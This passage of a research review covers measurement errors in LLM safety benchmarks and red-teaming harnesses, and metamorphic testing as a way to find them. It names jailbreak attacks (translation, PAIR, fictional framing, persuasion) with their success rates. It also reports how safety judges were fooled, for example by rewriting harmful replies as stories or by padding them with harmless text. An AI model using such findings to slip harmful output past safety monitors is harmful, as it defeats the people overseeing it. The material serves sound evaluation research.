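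The early account reported that the keyword rules would have created or reversed five findings. The revised paper compares five exploratory findings under the keyword rules and a language-model judge, and reports that the keyword rules would have created, reversed or overstated four of them. In one, DeepSeek appeared to soften by 14.2 points on borderline questions under the keyword rules, but moved 3.6 points in the opposite direction under the language-model judge. In another, the keyword rules found leaked information in 160 of 407 intermediate replies (39.3%), while the language model found it in 18 (4.4%). The fifth finding held under both methods, with unnecessary refusals under one scaffold falling by 15.3 points with one method and 13.7 with the other.

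The keyword rules failed mainly on long refusals, which they labelled as partial compliance. The error came from using keywords to measure compliance, not from a coding bug, because a refusal explained at length shares many words with helpful answers.

The comparison assumes that the language-model judge is the better one, but the evidence only partly supports this. A second model, Claude Opus 4.6, gave the same label in 94.7% of 3,451 comparisons. GPT-5.2 rescored 50 replies from the refusal benchmark and agreed much less with the existing labels (kappa = 0.49). These checks only compare models with each other, and models can share mistakes. The study shows that several conclusions depended on the judge, but it is weaker evidence that the new conclusions are correct.

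### The effect of answer format

Three of the four benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, although people usually talk to a model in free text. To measure the difference, Gringras gave five models 220 questions in both forms, for 4,400 answers in total. The comparison also included MMLU (a general knowledge exam) and the control questions about AI.

| Test | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference in points |
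|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Questions about AI (control) | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU (control) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

The format also affected the ranking. GPT-5.2 resisted sycophancy best in the multiple-choice format, scoring 57.1% to Opus 4.6's 42.1%. In the open-ended format, Opus 4.6 led with 75.0% to GPT-5.2's 60.0%.

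The experiment changed the scoring along with the format, so the higher open-ended scores do not by themselves show that models behave more safely in free text. A fixed rule graded the multiple-choice answers, and a language model graded the open-ended ones. A lenient judge could also have produced the higher scores. Open-ended scores fell on MMLU, which suggests the judge was not lenient about everything, but each benchmark had its own grading instructions, so the judge could still have been lenient about bias and strict about facts. The MMLU comparison was also flawed, because three of the 50 questions referred to answer options that the open-ended version did not show. Without those questions, the fall for models called directly was 6.0 points instead of 8.8.

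The early account gave the multiple-choice score on BBQ as 83.0%, a gap of 16.2 points from the open-ended score. The revised paper gives 94.3% with the same open-ended score, which cuts the gap by more than two thirds. The gaps on the three safety benchmarks still fall in the range of 5 to 20 points, but two are now at the bottom of it.

Either format can be a sensible choice. According to the early account, developers did not state which one they had used in any of the major model reports that Gringras had reviewed. If two developers used different formats, their published scores can differ by more than their models do.

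The way a harness scores unreadable answers can reverse the apparent effect of a scaffold. One scaffold appeared to lower Gemini's score on the multiple-choice tests by 1.6 points if unreadable answers counted as unsafe, and to raise it by 0.6 points if they were left out. Scores also depend on where the harness looks for the answer. Llama 4 often reasons at length before it chooses an option, and its BBQ score in one condition rose from 76.7% to 93.0% when the code took the last marked answer in the reply.

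### Missing options that looked like a loss of safety

The study's main result was a drop in safety under a scaffold called map-reduce, in which the model splits a question into smaller ones, answers each in a separate call, and combines the answers. The average safety score fell from 75.9% with direct questions to 68.6% with map-reduce, or one additional failure for every 14 questions.

Gringras then recorded what each call received. The first and last calls received the full question with its answer options. The 423 calls in between worked on the question, but only eight of them contained anything that looked like an answer option. Some of the questions had no options to begin with. In effect, the scaffold turned multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones and then asked for a letter as the answer.

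To measure the effect, Gringras passed the options on to every call and repeated the test on 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA. Opus 4.6 gave 189 safe answers directly, 157 under map-reduce, and 186 under map-reduce with the options restored. DeepSeek's counts were 162, 101 and 141. Restoring the options recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four models. It recovered none for Llama 4, which gave 158 safe answers directly and 143 under map-reduce, with or without the options.

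This case is hard to classify as one kind of error. The drop is real for anyone who deploys a model with this scaffold and asks it multiple-choice questions. But it is largely invalid as evidence that splitting up a task weakens a model's safety training, at least for the four models that recovered. The repair also changed the wording of the prompts, so the remaining loss could have several causes.

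### Eight attacks and three judges

In red teaming, the choice of judge can have a much larger effect than any of these. Nguyen and colleagues tried eight kinds of attack on three small models with the same 50 harmful requests, which gives 150 cases per attack. They scored the results with a keyword rule, a trained classifier, and a language model that followed written grading instructions. The attack success rates (ASRs) for four of the attacks and for the plain requests were:

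| Attack | Keyword rule | Classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Repeated revision of the prompt by another model (PAIR) | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Fictional framing | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive wording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| No attack | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Translation ranked first of the eight attacks under the keyword rule and the classifier but last under the language model, where its 2.7% was below the 8.0% for plain requests. The choice of grading method therefore determines whether translation appears to be the most dangerous attack in the set or less effective at obtaining harmful help than a plain request.

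Replies that translated the request instead of answering it explain only part of the gap between the judges. For Vicuna, the keyword rule counted all 50 requests as successes, while the language-model judge counted 3. Nguyen and colleagues found 31 translations among Vicuna's replies, which account for at most two thirds of the 47 disputed requests. The remaining disagreements might come from vague answers, incoherent text or mistakes by the language-model judge, but nobody can tell which without independent labels.

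The judges differ in more than strictness. The classifier rejected every reply to the fictional framing, while the language model accepted more than a third of the cases. The differences between the columns also reflect how replies were selected, because the judges did not always grade the same text. When an attack produced several replies, the keyword rule counted a success if any of them passed, and the language model's result was its highest score for any reply. The classifier graded only one reply, which a separate program had selected.

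The low figure for translation is the more plausible one, but the language model's other figures deserve more caution. Nobody has checked this judge against human labels for these replies. The same model, Qwen3-30B, also wrote the prompts for the persuasion attack and guided PAIR, so it scored attacks it had helped to produce. The persuasion attack on Vicuna averaged 1.0, the maximum score, which means all 50 requests received top marks. This could indicate a scoring fault, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the code for selecting and rescaling scores still needs verification.

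A follow-up experiment on Vicuna changed only the procedure of two attacks. Originally, the fictional framing got one reply per request and scored 32%, while an attack that rewrites the request got up to 25 replies and scored 64%. Nguyen and colleagues then allowed each attack up to five replies. The fictional framing rose to 66% and the rewriting attack fell to 16%. The rewriting attack was also cut from five starting points to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal. Both procedures are legitimate, and a paper that reported only one would mislead readers about which attack is stronger.

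The researchers also sent Llama 2 each of the 50 plain requests 100 times. The keyword rule found at least one success for every request, an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%. Grading by the language model gave 50%, and an informal reading by one of the researchers gave about 42%. Some of the supposed successes were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request.

### How a judge's errors change the score

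Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for how a judge's errors affect the measured attack success rate (ASR). With one reply per request, the expected ASR is TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where TPR and FPR are the judge's true and false positive rates and α is the true success rate.

Suppose an attack truly succeeds on 10% of requests and the judge flags 90% of the harmful replies. If the judge also flags 5% of the harmless replies, the expected reported attack success rate (ASR) is 0.9 × 10% + 0.05 × 90% = 13.5%. If it flags 20% of them, the expected reported ASR is 9% + 18% = 27%, and two thirds of the reported successes are false.

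False alarms matter more as models become safer, because there are more harmless replies to mislabel. For a model that never gives a harmful answer, the expected attack success rate (ASR) equals the judge's false positive rate, which is 20% for the second judge.

Unequal error rates can also reverse a ranking. A second attack might succeed only 5% of the time but produce odd replies that lead the judge to wrongly flag 20% of its failures. Its expected ASR would be 4.5% + 19% = 23.5%, so it would look much stronger than the first attack, at 13.5%, although it works half as often. The keyword rule seems to have inflated the translation attack's ASR in this way.

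Solving the equation for α gives a correction:

$$\hat{\alpha} = \frac{\text{ASR} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

In the first example, (13.5% − 5%) / (90% − 5%) = 10%. In the second, (27% − 20%) / (90% − 20%) = 10%. The correction recovers the true rate in both examples because the error rates are known exactly. In practice, a researcher has to estimate those rates by comparing the judge's labels with trusted labels on a sample of replies.

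Small samples make the result very uncertain. If a judge wrongly flags 5 of 100 harmless replies, its long-run false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. Even if the TPR is known exactly, an observed ASR of 13.5% would then correspond to a true ASR of about 13% at the low end of that range and 3% at the high end.

The correction also fails if the error rates were measured on a different kind of reply. A researcher might measure an FPR of 5% on ordinary refusals and apply it to translated replies, for which the true figure is 20%. The corrected value would be (27% − 5%) / 85%, or about 26%, when the right answer is 10%. Estimating the rates separately for each attack and model fixes this but takes more labelling. Experiments that alter replies in controlled ways can show where a judge's error rates are likely to change.

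The correction works poorly when the judge barely distinguishes harmful replies from harmless ones. If it flags both equally often, the denominator is zero and the ASR contains no information about α. If the two rates are close, the correction greatly amplifies sampling noise. For example, with 200 requests, a true rate of 10%, and a judge that flags 60% of harmful replies and 50% of harmless ones, the standard error of the observed ASR is about 3.5 points. Dividing by the difference between the judge's two rates, 0.1, raises it to 35 points. Noise can also push the estimate below zero, for instance when the observed ASR is 4% and the FPR is 5%.

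The formula applies to single replies, but many evaluations count a request as a success if the judge flags any of several replies, which makes false alarms more likely. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 replies is 1 − 0.99^50, or 39.5%. Nguyen and colleagues use this example to argue that researchers should validate the complete procedure, including the selection of replies, and not only the judge's accuracy on single replies.

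Corrections of this kind cannot repair a fault that occurs before the judge, such as a wrong prompt or a call to the wrong model. They also do not help if people disagree about what counts as harmful, because the true rate is then undefined. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a deliberately absurd criterion that makes a reply undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". A judge could apply that rule without error and still provide no information about safety.

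### Kinds of error and their frequency

The reported cases include all three kinds of problem, and they came to light in different ways:

| Case | Kind | How researchers found it |
|---|---|---|
| Different scores on GSM8K | Bug in parsing, combined with an unaligned token limit | Three teams compared results, code and logs |
| The word "I" read as an answer | Bug | Reading replies next to scores |
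| BBQ options missing from the prompt | Bug | Reading the prompts |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded as Gemini 3 Pro | Bug | Checking records against the protocol |
| Multiple-choice or open-ended questions | Unreported choice | Asking the same questions in both forms |
| Number of attempts per attack | Choice that misleads if unreported | Repeating the attacks with other limits |
| Long refusals labelled as compliance | Invalid measure | Rescoring with another judge |
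| Map-reduce as evidence of weaker safety training | Invalid measure | Recording the input to each call |
| Translated requests counted as successes | Invalid measure | Rescoring and reading 50 replies |

Cases like these prove that an error can happen and often show exactly how, but they cannot show how often it happens, because nobody knows how many harnesses researchers have examined without finding an error or have never examined. For example, one of the three institutes had to correct its GSM8K score, but this does not suggest that a third of all harnesses are faulty.

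The cases are also not a fair sample of all errors. Researchers are more likely to investigate a gap of 48 points or a rate of exactly 0% than a difference of two points in the expected direction. If surprising and unsurprising errors were equally common, and researchers found 80% of the first and 10% of the second, eight out of nine known errors would be surprising. Because errors that lower an ASR are easier to miss, the cases are poor evidence on whether harness errors more often make models look dangerous or safe.

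Publication adds a further bias. Gringras reported several errors in a single project, but that project may have had more errors than most, or Gringras may have looked harder for them and been more open about them. If a paper mentions no errors, there may have been none, or nobody may have read the raw replies. To estimate how common such errors are, researchers would have to run the same checks on a random sample of harnesses, including those whose results look ordinary.

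## How metamorphic testing works, and relations for a red-teaming harness

Researchers found most of the errors described so far because a result looked odd or another team had measured the same thing. Metamorphic testing can expose a fault in a harness even when its results look ordinary and nobody else has run it. The tester only needs to know how a change to the input should affect the output, not the right output for any input.

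*Testing and Validating Machine Learning Classifiers by Metamorphic Testing* (Xie, Ho and colleagues, 2010) explains the method using a program that computes the standard deviation of a list of numbers, which measures how far they spread around their average. If the program returns 3.7 for a list of 10,000 measurements, nobody can tell by looking whether that is right. But the result must stay at 3.7 if the tester reorders the numbers or multiplies them all by −1, and must become 7.4 if the tester doubles them. If the program returns 3.9 after the reordering, it has a fault.

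### Source inputs, follow-up inputs and relations

Let f be the program under test. The tester chooses a source input x₁, applies a transformation to get a follow-up input x₂, runs the program on both, and compares the outputs. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write a metamorphic relation as an implication:

$$R_i(x_1,\dots,x_n) \Rightarrow R_o(f(x_1),\dots,f(x_n)), \qquad n \ge 2$$

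Here R_i is a relation between the inputs and R_o is a relation between the outputs. In the doubling example, R_i is x₂ = 2x₁ and R_o is f(x₂) = 2f(x₁). The test fails when the inputs satisfy R_i but the outputs do not satisfy R_o. The tester defines the relation once and can apply it to any number of lists.

For a red-teaming harness, let f(D) be the attack success rate it computes for a set of requests D with fixed replies, and let π(D) be the same set in a different order. The relation is f(π(D)) = f(D). If the harness prints 15% for one order and 14% for the other, at least one figure is wrong, though the test does not show which. Matching figures may still be wrong, because the same error can affect both runs.

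Zheng and colleagues give a broader definition, in which one relation covers the inputs and outputs together, so the tester can use the source output to build the follow-up input. For example, after a run on 200 requests, the tester can keep only the requests that the harness counted as successes and recompute the ASR from the same replies and labels, which must give 100%.

### From shortest paths to classifiers

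Chen, Cheung and Yiu introduced the method in *Metamorphic Testing* (1998). They observed that testers usually set aside a test that reveals no error, and proposed building new tests from it. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points, x and y, in a network. If the network is large, checking that no shorter route exists is impractical. But if the connections work in both directions, the distance from y to x must equal the distance from x to y. The distances from x to any point on the route and from that point to y must also add up to the total.

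Another of their examples is a faulty program that solves systems of linear equations, such as this one:

$$\begin{aligned} x+2y+3z&=1\\ 2x+2y+3z&=1\\ 3x+3y+3z&=1 \end{aligned}$$

The program returns x = 0, y = 0 and z = 1/3, and substituting these values into the equations confirms that they are correct. When the tester swaps the second and third equations, which cannot affect the solution, the program reports that there is no solution. The fault is in how the program chooses an equation to work with at each step, and the original order did not trigger it. Checking a harness's labels by hand has the same limit, because code that labels one reply correctly may fail on another.

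Xie and colleagues later applied the method to two programs in Weka, a popular machine learning package. Both are classifiers, which learn from labelled examples and then label new ones. The team wrote 11 relations and sorted them into necessary properties, which any correct version of the program must satisfy, and expectations, which a correct version may violate. One relation was that renaming the labels should only rename the answer. The nearest-neighbour classifier, which picks the most common label among the most similar examples, broke this relation when two labels tied, because it chose whichever came first. This may surprise a user, but it is not a defect, since a program has to break ties somehow. The other program, a naive Bayes classifier, violated necessary properties. For example, its answer could change when the tester rescaled all the numbers in the same way, partly because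 the code rounded them too coarsely.

To measure how well the relations detect faults, Xie and colleagues also made mutants, which are copies of each program with one deliberate fault. The relations detected 19 of the 24 usable mutants of the nearest-neighbour program and 20 of the 26 for the naive Bayes program. The rescaling relation alone detected 18 of the naive Bayes mutants but none of the nearest-neighbour mutants, so a relation that works well on one program may be useless on another.

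Some mutants produced believable results. One nearest-neighbour mutant overwrote a running total instead of adding to it, so only the last of several measurements affected the answer. On data with clearly separated categories, it mislabelled only 1.55% of examples, compared with 0.06% for the original program. That error rate alone would not suggest a fault, but six relations revealed it.

For this mutant, between 1.67% and 27% of input pairs violated these relations, depending on the relation. If each pair has an independent chance v of revealing the fault, m pairs reveal it with probability 1 − (1 − v)^m. A 95% chance of detection then takes 10 pairs at the 27% rate and 178 at the 1.67% rate. A tester who shuffles a dataset once and sees no change has therefore learned little about faults that only certain orders trigger.

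Metamorphic testing later spread to software that processes language. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method and tool that includes invariance tests, in which the output should stay the same, and directional tests, in which it should change in a stated way. In one of the paper's user studies, a team responsible for a commercial program that detects positive and negative opinions found new bugs with CheckList, even though they had already tested the program extensively.

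### Stored replies and stub models

A metamorphic test of the harness code needs fixed replies from the target model. Suppose a tester shuffles the 200 requests, sends them to the model again, and sees the ASR move from 20% to 23%. The ASR may have changed only because the model answered differently. If every request had a 20% chance of success in each run, the difference in ASR between two identical runs would have a standard error of 4 percentage points.

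The simplest remedy is to save the replies from one run to a file and use them for both the source and the follow-up test. For each reply, the file should contain the request identifier, attempt number, prompt and raw response, including any error message. But saved replies cannot test the code that builds the prompts and makes the calls, because the harness skips that code when it reads from a file.

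A stub model solves this problem. The harness calls the stub as it would call the target model, and the stub records the prompt and returns a fixed reply. The stub should choose the reply by request identifier and attempt number rather than the order of calls. Otherwise, shuffling the requests would pair them with different replies, and the ASR could change even though the harness has no fault. Unless the tester is examining the judge, a fixed table of labels should replace it too.

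In *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models*, Christakis, Eniser and colleagues tested a program that lands a simulated spacecraft in a game with random events. Lowering the ground gives the craft more time, so the number of successful landings in ten games should not fall. They gave the original game and its easier version the same random seed, the number from which a computer generates its random events, so bad luck could not make the easier game harder. A fixed seed gives less protection with a language model. Zheng and colleagues warn that differences in software and hardware can make a model's output vary even when it always picks the most likely word.

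Many published metamorphic tests examine the model itself. In one test, Cho and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether one sentence followed from another. It answered "neutral" for the original text and "entailment" for a paraphrase, so at least one answer was wrong. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) describes similar work on safety by Xing and colleagues, who wrote seven relations to check whether a model's safety behaviour stays consistent under controlled changes to the input.

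A paraphrase test run on a live target model cannot show that a red-teaming harness is faulty. If paraphrasing a request turns a refusal into a harmful answer, the harness may have recorded both replies correctly, in which case the inconsistency is in the model. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) makes a similar point about software built around language models: a failed test in ordinary software points to a place in the code, but a failure in this kind of software may come from the model's billions of parameters. If the target model is replaced with a stub that gives the same reply to a request and its paraphrase, any change in the attack success rate (ASR) must come from the harness.

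### Relations for each stage

The table lists relations for the 200-request harness. All of them assume fixed replies, and those for the dataset, inference and aggregation stages also assume fixed labels.

| Stage | Change | Required result | A fault that can violate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Shuffle the requests | Same ASR | The code matches replies to requests by position |
| Dataset | Include every request twice | Same ASR | The code always divides by 200 |
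| Prompt | Switch the attack on | The stub receives different prompts, but the judge receives the same original requests | The code sends the plain requests |
| Inference | Make calls in parallel instead of one at a time | Same ASR | The code saves replies under the wrong request |
| Inference | Replace one reply with a failed call | One more failed call in the log | The code saves the error message as a reply |
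| Extraction and scoring | Add blank lines to a reply | Same label | The judge receives only the first paragraph |
| Extraction and scoring | Replace a refusal with a harmful answer | Label changes from harmless to harmful | The judge receives empty text |
| Extraction and scoring | Lower the cutoff for success from 5 to 3 | ASR does not fall | The code reverses the comparison |
| Aggregation | Raise K on the same stored replies | ASR does not fall | The code counts only the last reply |

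The tester has to duplicate the whole dataset and keep the same replies for each copy. If 30 of 200 requests succeed, duplicating all 200 gives 60 successes out of 400, so the attack success rate (ASR) is still 15%. A harness that always divides by 200 would print 30%. But if the tester duplicates only the 30 successes, the correct ASR becomes 60 out of 230, or 26.1%, so the change isn't evidence of a bug.

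The relation for K, the number of attempts per request, follows from the definition of the ASR. Let S_K be the set of requests with at least one harmful reply among their first K. Every request in S_K is also in S_{K+1}, because an extra reply cannot remove a success that has already occurred. Therefore

$$S_K \subseteq S_{K+1} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{ASR}_K \le \text{ASR}_{K+1}$$

This holds only if the first K replies stay the same. The ASR can fall by chance if the tester asks the model for a fresh set of K + 1 replies, but if the tester keeps the stored replies and adds one, any fall is a bug. For example, if only the third reply to a request is harmful, a harness that checks only the last reply counts a success at K = 3 but not at K = 4.

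The relation for the prompt stage would expose the bug from the opening example, in which the target model receives the plain requests instead of the rewritten ones. Because of this bug, the stub's log would contain the same plain requests with the attack on and off. The relation also checks that the judge receives the original wording, since a judge given the encoded or translated request may not be able to determine whether the reply answers it.

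The failed-call relation covers the log as well as the ASR. If a harness counts failed calls as resistance, replacing a refusal with a timeout doesn't change the ASR, but the number of failed calls in the log should still rise by one. Erdem's early draft would have failed this test because it counted 91 messages from overloaded servers as refusals.

Real results can also be used to test the cutoff relation. Wan and colleagues got a higher ASR with the lower cutoff, as the relation requires. This rules out a reversed comparison but does not show that either figure is right.

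### A harness that always reports zero

A harness that prints an ASR of 0% for every input passes every relation that requires the ASR to stay the same, because f(D) = f(π(D)) = 0 for any dataset D and any shuffle π. It also passes the relations for K and the cutoff, because its ASR never falls. A harness that always prints 35% passes for the same reasons. A tester could run thousands of these tests without learning that the program ignores its input.

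*MTGP* (2023) gives a simple example of the remedy, using two relations for a program that counts the odd numbers in a list. Adding even numbers must leave the count unchanged, and adding odd numbers must increase it. A program that always prints 0 satisfies the first relation but violates the second.

To test the harness, the tester can replace refusals with harmful answers. Suppose 20 requests have no harmful reply and the tester gives each of them one. With 200 requests in total, the ASR must rise by exactly 10 points. The harness that always prints 0% fails this test, and so does one that loses half of the new replies, because its ASR rises by only 5 points. A test that required only a rise would miss the second bug, so it is better to require the exact amount. The tester can do this only if they also set the labels or are sure how the judge should label the new answers.

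Relations used in practice often require the output to stay the same. Most of the 191 relations that Cho and colleagues collected from research on language software require equivalent outputs. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (Asgari, de Koning and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 studies of models that process computer code, all of which tested whether the models cope with small changes or changes that preserve the code's meaning.

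Even some directional relations allow the output to stay the same. The spacecraft test by Christakis and colleagues requires that an easier game bring no fewer landings, so a program that crashes every time passes. Ludwick and Hsiao (2026), in *SANE*, use an AI agent to write metamorphic tests for language-model judges. In one test of a toxicity judge, the agent took a neutral text about energy audits and added a passage that belittles a neighbourhood association without swearing. The relation is

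$$s_{\text{aug}} \ge s_{\text{base}} - \varepsilon$$

where s_base and s_aug are the toxicity scores before and after the addition, and ε is a tolerance for random variation. A judge that gives every text a score of 0 satisfies this relation for any ε.

Jung and Chang (2026), in *Metamorphic Evidence as a Runtime Reliability Signal for Small Language Models*, used both kinds of change to detect wrong answers to mathematical word problems: one edit that should preserve the answer and another, such as reversing a comparison, that should change it. They point out that only the answer-changing edit can expose a model that ignores the new condition and repeats a memorised result. In their experiment, however, the answer-preserving edit provided most of the useful information, and the other added little.

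That result concerns mathematics and small models, so it does not show that directional relations are unimportant for harnesses. A harness can easily ignore replies by mistake, as when a newline rule cut off Qwen3.6's answers in the audit by Berriche and colleagues. Shuffling the requests would not reveal this fault, but a stub model that returns a harmful answer beginning with a newline could.

A directional relation can reveal a judge that ignores relevant changes, but it can also pass for the wrong reason. Suppose a judge labels every reply over 500 characters harmful. Replacing a short refusal with a long harmful answer changes the label, as the relation requires, but only because the answer is longer. To expose this judge, the tester has to lengthen the refusal without adding anything harmful and check that the label stays the same. This check is an invariance relation, which reveals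 a judge that reacts to irrelevant changes.

The tester also has to choose source inputs carefully, because a relation may hold for only some of them. *Bug or not Bug?* (2023) includes tests of simple arithmetic programs with the relation that multiplying the operands by a constant greater than 1 should increase the result. Correct programs violate it when the result is zero. Similarly, adding a harmful reply to a request that already counts as a success leaves the ASR unchanged, so the relation that the ASR should rise applies only to requests with no success so far.

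### Random labels and paired comparisons

Computing a score from stored labels involves no randomness, so a single violation after shuffling them proves that the code has a fault. A language-model judge may label the same reply differently each time, so a few changed labels don't prove a fault. Zheng and colleagues recommend running such tests repeatedly and checking whether the violations are statistically significant.

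Suppose a judge labels 200 stored replies, one per request. The tester then changes only the layout of the replies and has the judge label them again. If 14 labels change from harmful to safe and 4 from safe to harmful, the ASR falls by 10/200, or 5 percentage points.

To see whether chance could explain this, the tester looks only at the 18 labels that changed. If the layout has no systematic effect, a change in either direction is equally likely, like heads or tails. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4, in either direction, is

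$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{4}\binom{18}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{18} = \frac{8096}{262144} \approx 0.03$$

This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test. Chance alone would produce such a split about 3% of the time, so the result is fair evidence that the new layout lowers the ASR.

Comparing only the two totals would miss this. If the ASR fell from 60 successes in 200 to 50 in 200, a standard test for two independent samples would give a p-value of about 0.26. But these samples are not independent, because they contain the same replies. Pairing the labels by reply removes the variation that comes from differences between replies, which is most of it. A harness therefore has to save each label with its reply's identifier, not only the final percentage.

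Now suppose that 20 labels change from harmful to safe and 20 change from safe to harmful. The ASR stays the same and the test gives p = 1, even though 40 of the 200 labels changed. A relation that compares only the ASR would pass, while one that compares each label would show 40 violations. The unchanged ASR could hide false conclusions about parts of the data. If the 20 new "safe" labels all concern weapons and the 20 new "harmful" ones all concern fraud, the harness would rate the model safer on weapons and more dangerous on fraud because of the layout.

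McNemar's test measures whether the label changes lean in one direction, not whether there are too many of them. To get a baseline for the number of changes, the tester has the judge label the original replies twice. If 6 labels differ between those two runs, 40 is far more than random variation would explain, and the layout probably matters. If 38 differ, the layout has little visible effect, and the problem is the judge's inconsistency.

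Some testers instead set a tolerance and ignore any smaller change. With 200 requests, a tolerance of 3 points on the ASR would overlook a bug that loses five successes, because the ASR falls by only 2.5 points. As *A semantic mutation metric for metamorphic relation adequacy in scientific computing programs* (2026) proves for numerical software, a tighter tolerance exposes more faulty programs but also flags more correct ones. Exact relations on stored labels need no tolerance, so a tester should not apply the judge's tolerance to the code that adds up the labels.

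Running many tests also makes false alarms more likely. With 20 independent relations and a threshold of p < 0.05 for each, a faultless judge has up to a 64% chance of failing at least one. The tester can set a stricter threshold or repeat any failed test on new replies.

### When "same meaning" is not the same

An invariance test assumes that the change does not affect the right answer. This is certain when the tester shuffles the requests, but much less certain when the tester rewords a text. For example, the AdvBench request is for a letter to someone's employer containing false accusations. Rewording this as "a letter of complaint about an employee" removes the falsehood and most of the harm. A judge that labels the same letter harmful under the original request and harmless under the paraphrase may therefore be right both times.

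Such mistakes are common in tests of language software. Cho and colleagues examined 937 violations by hand and found that only about 60% were real errors by the model. Terragni, a co-author, explains that a paraphrase or even a misspelling can change the meaning, and that two different outputs may both be acceptable. The program that decides whether two outputs mean the same thing can also be wrong. These tests covered ordinary language tasks, and the share of real errors could be higher or lower for judges of harmful content.

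Whether a change matters also depends on the kind of output. Zheng and colleagues illustrate an invariance relation by replacing "The movie is good" with "The movie is excellent", which should leave the label "positive" unchanged. With the same replacement, a program that predicts star ratings could correctly go from four stars to five. Similarly, a rewording may rightly change a judge's grade on a scale of 1 to 5 without changing its yes-or-no label. If the cutoff lies between the two grades, the label changes too.

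Changing the formatting can affect whether a text meets the judge's criterion, even though it seems safer than changing the wording. Ludwick and Hsiao point out that formatting may be irrelevant when a judge assesses whether a summary is faithful to its source, but directly relevant when it assesses professionalism. Similarly, added detail should lower a score for concision but can raise one for coverage. In red teaming, blank lines don't affect whether a threatening letter is harmful. But if the judge has to decide whether a malicious program would run, removing line breaks and indentation can change the answer, because they are part of the syntax in languages such as Python.

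A change meant to alter the correct answer may also fail to do so. Jung and Chang sometimes doubled a number in a mathematical problem, which changes the answer only if the calculation uses that number. Similarly, inserting one dangerous sentence into a refusal in a red-teaming test may not make the reply harmful under a criterion that requires complete, usable instructions. It is more reliable to replace the refusal with a full harmful answer that people have checked against the judge's written criterion.

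Ludwick and Hsiao divide the validity of a test case into three questions. The first is whether the planned change and its expected effect fit the judge's criterion. The second is whether the new text actually carries out the change, and the third is whether the expected effect applies to this particular pair of texts. In their experiment with five judges, 81.2% of the planned changes fitted the criterion. Of the test cases written for those, 70.8% carried out the change, and the expected effect applied to 98.7% of the ones that did. Multiplying the three gives the share of valid cases:

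$$0.812 \times 0.708 \times 0.987 \approx 0.57$$

The weakest step was writing a text that makes the intended change. Another language model, GPT-5.2, made all these assessments by majority vote over three runs, with no human check, so the true share of valid cases could differ. Ludwick and Hsiao excluded the invalid cases before counting violations as faults in a judge.

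## Experiments that perturb what safety judges and benchmarks see

A red-teaming judge should give the same verdict on a harmful answer whether the answer is a list, a news report or a short story. Since 2024, several teams have tested this by editing stored replies and predicting how the edits should affect the verdicts. Others have edited the requests in whole benchmarks and rerun the target models. A failed prediction is easier to trace when the replies are stored, because the target model cannot have caused it.

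### Changing the style of a reply

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) used 100 replies from a public dataset, half of which had been labelled harmful by a majority of their three annotators. A language model rewrote each reply as a bulleted list, as formal news and as a story. A human annotator then labelled the rewritten versions without seeing the original labels. The new labels matched the old ones for 99% to 100% of the replies, so the rewriting had hardly changed whether they were harmful.

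Four judges, all small language models specialised for safety, labelled the replies. One comes with HarmBench, a widely used red-teaming benchmark. The table shows how many of the 50 harmful replies each judge labelled safe:

| Judge | Original | List | News | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench judge | 6 | 7 | 12 | 18 |
| ShieldGemma | 25 | 24 | 26 | 35 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| WildGuard | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

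The HarmBench judge had the largest increase in missed harmful replies, from 6 to 18, which raised its false-negative rate (the share of harmful replies that it misses) by 0.24. It also raised fewer false alarms on the stories, 7 instead of 11. An attack success rate (ASR) based on its labels would therefore fall from 55% to 39%, although the true rate is 50% in both cases.

This rise is unlikely to be due to chance. Even in the least favourable case, where the judge newly missed 18 replies and newly caught the 6 it had missed before, a split at least that uneven would occur about 2% of the time if style had no effect. WildGuard's rise from 1 to 6 could more easily be chance, because even the clearest possible split, 5 to 0, has a probability of about 6%. These violations are the judges' errors, because no target model took part and the harmful content stayed the same.

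Eiras and colleagues also added harmless text to the replies without removing anything harmful. When they put this text before and after each reply, WildGuard, the most accurate judge on the original replies, labelled all 100 safe. The same change did not make the HarmBench judge miss more harmful replies, but adding a long enough harmless passage at the end raised its misses from 6 to 47 out of 50. The judges' accuracy on the original replies would not have predicted which one would fail.

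### Joining replies together

Some attacks spread over a long conversation, and a judge may have to grade all of it at once. Fandina, Choshen and colleagues (2024), in *How Safe is Your Safety Metric?*, tested judges on such input by joining short exchanges. They collected one model's replies to 1,000 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, and had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o grade each reply from 1 (safest) to 5. For each judge, they took 50 exchanges that it had graded 4 or 5 and formed 1,000 random groups of four. If J is 1 for an unsafe verdict, p is a prompt and r is a reply, the relation is

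$$J(p_1,r_1)=\dots=J(p_4,r_4)=1 \;\Rightarrow\; J(p_1p_2p_3p_4,\; r_1r_2r_3r_4)=1$$

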